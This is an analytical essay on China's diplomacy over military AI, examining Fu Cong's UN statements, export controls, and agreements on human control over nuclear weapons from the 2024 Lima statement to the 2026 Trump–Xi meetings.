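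China's armed forces are pursuing the technology too. In his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. In September 2025 the army showed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles at a parade in Beijing. Observers can't tell from a parade how much these machines can do on their own or how well they work. But the parade and the air force's 2018 drone swarm contest leave little doubt that China is taking part in the competition Fu warns about.

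China usually replies that its defence policy is defensive, and the reference to "legitimate defense capabilities" in the April 2025 submission fits that reply. But a swarm bought to repel an invasion could also support one, and a neighbour has to plan for both. "Absolute" advantage is also a loose standard, because a country can build a large lead and deny that it is absolute. The standard mainly constrains whichever country is ahead, which China presumably takes to be the United States, though between China and its smaller neighbours it would constrain China.

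Fu may still be sincere. A government can dislike an arms race and still take part in one, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. The two countries eventually agreed on numerical limits, but they could count each other's missile silos from satellites, which is not possible with software.

### What "human control" would require

Fu's remaining safeguard is human control, and the Chinese wording has varied:

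| Date | Whose words | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Fu | AI under human control "at all times" |
| December 2024 | Fu | "Relevant technologies" reliable and controllable enough to be under human control |
| April 2025 | Chinese submission | "Relevant weapon systems" under human control |
| September 2026 | Fu | Humans always keep the final decision |
| November 2026 | Fu | AI always under human control |

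These requirements could lead to different results for the same weapon. Nobody has to watch a Harpy after launch, so a rule requiring control "at all times" would seem to forbid it. But the officer who launched it arguably made the final decision, so the September 2026 wording might allow it. Under the April 2025 wording, somebody would first have to decide whether the Harpy was "relevant".

None of the five specifies the stage at which a person must be involved, what that person must know about the target, or how long they must have to think. China came closer to a usable test in its 2022 paper to the GGE, which said that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. An engineer could at least build such a control and an inspector could test it, though jamming could stop it from working.

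Other governments are vague too. France's delegate told the Council in December 2024 that the decision to use force must "always ultimately be the responsibility of human beings". Geiss counts human control over the use of force among the principles on which countries broadly agree, but they would probably agree on much less if they had to define it. The vagueness weakens Fu's argument more than most others because he relies on human control to make free development safe. An officer who has only a few seconds to approve each target on a computer's list makes the final decision but has little control over what happens. Fu's own remarks in November about shrinking decision time point to this problem.

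### Technology barriers and export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, arguing that they would strengthen China's armed forces. In October 2024 Fu called such barriers "far-fetched in their relations to national security". He did not name the United States, but he evidently had these controls in mind.

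That is hard to reconcile with the first step of his own argument. If AI is changing how wars are fought, then the chips that train and run it matter to armies. Li had said as much in 2020, when he described AI as a technology with prominent civilian and military uses. Li also wanted export controls to keep dangerous technology away from terrorists, provided that all countries could take part and the rules did not discriminate. China therefore accepts export controls in principle but objects to being their target.

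Fu's claim about American motives, that the barriers were meant to consolidate a technology monopoly and contain other countries' development, is better supported. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in September 2022 that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. To Beijing, that must sound very much like a search for absolute advantage. The controls also affect Chinese companies that have nothing to do with weapons. Fu's appeal in November 2026 to every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes is a fair reply in their case, but it doesn't answer questions about weapons.

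Fu has offered several reasons to think that the barriers make war more likely. In October 2024 he said that developing countries shut out of technological progress could become "weak links in global security". This is plausible for cyberattacks, since hackers can work through badly protected computers anywhere. In September 2026 he said that exclusive groups would split technical standards and leave systems incompatible. That would be expensive, but rival armies have long used incompatible equipment, and it is not obvious why this would make them fight. He also argued that division into blocs leads to confrontation. That may be true, but the United States imposed its controls because it already saw China as a rival.

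Controls could ease the race by slowing one competitor, or intensify it by leading that competitor to spend more on its own chips and talk less to the other side. Fu has not given nearly enough evidence to show that the barriers are more dangerous than the weapons.

### The UN's work on military AI

The General Assembly took up military AI as a whole in December 2024 with resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea had introduced. South Korea's delegate told the UN Security Council that 165 states had supported the draft in the First Committee, but he did not list them. China responded under the resolution with a submission in April 2025, which shows that it was willing to take part in the process but not how it had voted. Russia was openly reluctant, telling the Council that it was "still premature" to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI.

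In October 2026 UNIDIR announced a new forum on military AI, to open on the 22nd and bring together governments, companies and researchers. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), the forum is part of a centre that UNIDIR set up that summer with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. ABC News reports no other Chinese involvement. China contributed before the forum opened, so its funding suggests an interest in the subject but does not commit it to whatever the forum produces. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, which may have made it easier for five rivals to fund the centre. He was more definite about the danger, warning that the margin for human judgment was narrowing, "including in the nuclear domain".

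## Human control over nuclear weapons

Fu wanted the nuclear powers to discuss AI well before he moved to New York. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only these five states as nuclear powers, and they call their regular talks the P5 process. The next day Fu, then Director-General of arms control, told reporters in Beijing that the talks should cover more. "Strategic stability goes beyond nuclear," he said, according to The Japan Times. He listed outer space, missile defence and "even AI and other emerging technologies". As reported, he proposed topics for the talks but not yet a rule about human control.

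### Why China would rather discuss technology than warheads

China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial, *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The United States had 1,770 deployed and Russia 1,710. A freeze would have left China with less than a third as many warheads as either rival had deployed, and even discussing numbers would have drawn attention to how fast China's arsenal was growing.

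A country with a small arsenal also has a particular reason to worry about technology, because its deterrent works only if some missiles survive a first strike and get past the enemy's defences. AI that helps satellites find mobile launchers could threaten that deterrent more than another few hundred American warheads would. Fu's agenda therefore addressed a real Chinese fear, but it would also have opened American strengths to negotiation without covering China's build-up.

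China gave its official reasons at length in a November 2025 white paper from its State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. China argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first, and that the other nuclear powers should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe", the same condition it attaches to a treaty on LAWS. It also argued that transparency about intentions is more useful at present than any other kind, a position that suits China because its policy is reassuring while its arsenal is growing.

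*Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, also supported starting with technology. It proposed that China and the United States share their assessments of AI and other new systems because China would not discuss numbers. But China coordinated the P5 process from August 2024 to August 2025, and its account of that year in the white paper mentions communication about nuclear policies but not AI. Fu's proposal seems to have had little effect on the P5 process.

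### From Seoul to Lima

The first international text on AI and nuclear weapons that China had to publicly accept or refuse came from outside the UN, in a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, governments adopted a non-binding Blueprint for Action. It called for "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as AFP reported in Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The full sentence covered actions critical to informing or executing a decision on nuclear use. About 60 of the 100 countries present endorsed the document, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. China attended but did not endorse it.

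The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer AFP's request for comment, so the explanations come from others. Reuters wrote that Washington had spent months trying to overcome China's "longstanding resistance to nuclear arms talks". Officials from the two countries met in November 2023, but the talks then stalled. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that China broke off talks on reducing nuclear risks in July 2024 and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. A Chinese nuclear promise to Washington in Seoul two months later would have come during that protest.

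China may also have disliked the forum, since Fu and his colleagues regularly object to rules that some countries write outside the UN. Or it may have disliked the reference to informing decisions, which extends to warning sensors and computer advice. Both explanations fit what China did next, but there is no direct evidence for either.

On 16 November 2024 Xi met President Biden in Lima and agreed to a narrower statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had made such a statement, according to NPR's report *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (The Public's Radio, 2024). The United States had less to concede, because a month earlier the Biden administration had explicitly prohibited using AI to get around its launch procedures, according to *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024).

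The most commonly reported reason for Xi's change of mind is timing. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and Shen Dingli, a scholar in Shanghai, told Reuters that China did not want relations "thrown into turmoil" before he took office. The agreement also required little of Xi, who did not have to discuss warheads, admit inspectors or, as far as anyone knows, change China's nuclear forces. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan called it an important first step, but Reuters reported that it was unclear whether any talks would follow.

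### How Fu reported the Lima statement

On 19 December 2024, Fu told the Security Council about the meeting, in the same speech in which he first warned it of an AI arms race. He said the two presidents had recalled their countries' dialogue on AI, had agreed on the need to address its risks, and wanted a prudent attitude to military AI. He then turned to nuclear weapons, but he did not invite other nuclear powers to make the same promise, and none of the three proposals at the end of his speech concerned nuclear weapons. He went straight on to warn against excessive caution about science. According to the live interpretation, preserved in a United Nations transcript, he said people should not "stop eating for fear of choking".

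Guterres had gone much further that morning, calling the integration of AI with nuclear weapons "particularly alarming" and saying that states must avoid it "at all costs".

The published versions of the sentence on human control over nuclear weapons differ. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) gives the American version. A Chinese spokesperson used the same English wording in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Han and Yang reported the Chinese-language readout for Xinhua. The official English record of Fu's speech is the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), which also contains Blinken's version.

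| Text | What it contains on nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| US readout | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Chinese ministry, in English | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Chinese-language readout | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 |
| Blinken, 19 December | "only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Fu, in the UN's English | "uphold the decision that nuclear weapons must be under the control of humans" |

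Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons concerns only who orders a strike, whereas control over the weapons themselves would also cover how armies store, move, aim and guide them. Russia's Poseidon, for example, is a nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to cross an ocean by itself. A president who personally ordered it to attack would have controlled the decision but would have little control over the drone on its way to the target.

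The difference almost certainly comes from translation. Fu spoke in Chinese, and the Chinese sentence is ambiguous. Its last word, 决定, means "decision", and Chinese puts a noun's description before the noun. The sentence can therefore mean that humans should control "the decision on using nuclear weapons", or that states should keep to "the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons". The UN's English is very close to the second reading but omits the word "use". The transcript of the live interpretation has the same odd phrase as the official record, so it was already in the English that delegates heard.

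Fu most likely repeated the agreed Chinese sentence, or something close to it, and the interpreter took it the second way. Only his Chinese text could confirm this. Without it, it would be a mistake to credit him with a wider promise than Xi made.

### Four uses of AI in a nuclear force

Governments operate nuclear weapons through a network of command, control and communications systems. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists the functions of these systems, which include watching for attacks, planning, making decisions and carrying out orders. AI could help with any of them, which raises the question of which uses the Lima statement rules out.

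AI could be used to detect incoming missiles from satellite and radar data. The Lima statement allows this because a person still decides how to respond, but that decision may be based on a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported several incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, rightly judged it a false alarm. RSIS points out that there is very little real data on which to train such a system, so one that did well in simulations could still fail in a crisis. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignores certain threats.

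AI that recommends a response is allowed too, provided that a leader can reject the advice, though that may be hard in practice. RSIS warns that a model's recommendations can seem more objective than a human's, and people under pressure may rely on them too much. A president with ten minutes to decide and one recommended option on the screen would still have the control that the Lima statement requires.

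Using AI to plan targets is probably less dangerous, since planners do most of this work in peacetime and can spend weeks checking the results. It becomes more worrying if AI rewrites the plans during a war. The Lima statement permits both uses, because a person must still decide whether to carry out the plan.

The Lima statement plainly forbids only AI that fires nuclear weapons without a human decision, and even this prohibition can be hard to apply. In a crisis, a leader might switch on a system that would launch missiles if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the capital. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, but reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. A government with a fully automatic version could argue that a human had made the decision by switching it on, since the statement does not specify when the decision must be made.

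The Seoul Blueprint would have done more to address the first two cases, the missile warning and the recommendation. Both inform the decision, so its wording would have required people to stay involved in producing them, though it did not specify how.

### Verification and no first use

Nobody can check whether China and the United States are following the Lima statement, because both keep their nuclear command systems secret, and inspectors would have as much trouble with the software as they would with a drone's. The statement also does not cover the use of AI for warning and advice, where it seems most likely to be useful and where a mistake could still lead to war.

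A shared minimum may have some value even without inspections. Chatham House thought the statement had reduced concern that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions and, perhaps more importantly, had shown that they could agree on something. That is fair, but the first benefit depends on how likely automation was to begin with. In the white paper, China describes the command of its nuclear forces as "highly centralized", with units following the orders of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party runs the armed forces. A party that guards its authority over the army so closely was never very likely to hand the launch decision to a machine, which makes the promise more believable but also less of a concession.

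A second answer relies on no first use, China's unconditional pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States. A government that plans to fire before enemy missiles land has to detect them, confirm the attack and decide within that time, so it has a strong reason to use AI. But a government willing to absorb an attack and retaliate later can take hours or days, so it has much less need for AI to speed up its decision. If China really follows this policy, its leaders should be under less pressure than their American or Russian counterparts.

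Evidence about China's forces has weakened this answer. In the same white paper that repeats the pledge, China reports that it is improving its "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". The Pentagon expects China to keep many of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030. American officials believe that China is moving towards launch on warning, which means firing once sensors detect an incoming attack. China could do this without formally abandoning no first use, since the enemy would have fired first. But China would again face the half-hour deadline and be tempted to let AI interpret the sensor data. If it fired on a false warning, it would break its pledge by accident.

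Early warning has other uses, such as moving mobile missiles out of danger. China also says in the white paper that it is making its forces better able to survive an attack, which would let its leaders wait before responding. The evidence therefore suggests that China wants the ability to respond quickly, but does not prove that it has adopted launch on warning. China's no-first-use policy offers some reassurance about AI in its nuclear forces, but it cannot replace rules on warning systems.

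### A wider rule at the UN

The General Assembly tried to write such a rule on 1 December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems. Unlike the Lima statement, this demand covers the whole network, including the parts that give warnings and advice. The Assembly did not forbid AI in these systems or define "control" or "oversight".

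China abstained, as did India and Pakistan. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the subject among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text ignored the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command, and RSIS reports that China's reasoning was similar.

If China abstained mainly because the Assembly had left out the benefits of AI, it presumably wants to keep the option of using AI somewhere in its nuclear command. That is consistent with Xi's promise in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. On the same day, 167 states voted for a more general resolution on military AI. China was not among the five states that opposed it or the five that abstained, so it almost certainly voted in favor. China apparently hesitated over the other resolution because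 it dealt with nuclear weapons.

The Assembly also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies affirming human control over their command systems. China had just had a good opportunity to do so in its arms control white paper, released on 27 November, four days before the vote. The paper, a statement by China rather than by Fu himself, covers nuclear policy at length and military AI in a separate section, but China did not mention the Lima statement in either. In the section on military AI, China again asked for human control of "relevant weapons systems", without saying whether these include nuclear weapons.

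### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, first in Beijing in May. Trump said afterwards that he had raised "denuclearization" and received "a very positive response". The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit, but announced that the presidents had agreed on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The White House repeated the phrase. Davenport observes that China applied the term to politics and economics as much as to the military balance. This meaning is even broader than Fu's in 2022, and at some point the term becomes too broad to be very useful in arms control.

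The two governments did discuss AI in Beijing, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result as a plan to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. On 23 September, Fu told the Security Council that humans must keep the final decision. The next day in Washington, Xi called for AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

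In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi came closest to the Lima statement. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

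A nuclear strike is surely a major military action, so the Shenzhen understanding ought to include what Biden and Xi agreed. But Bessent's quoted remarks do not single out nuclear weapons, and there is no clear sign that Trump and Xi renewed the Lima statement. His wording covers many more weapons than that statement did, but it may require less human control, since someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it. It is also an American official's account of a private conversation, whereas in 2024 both governments published the same English sentence. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).
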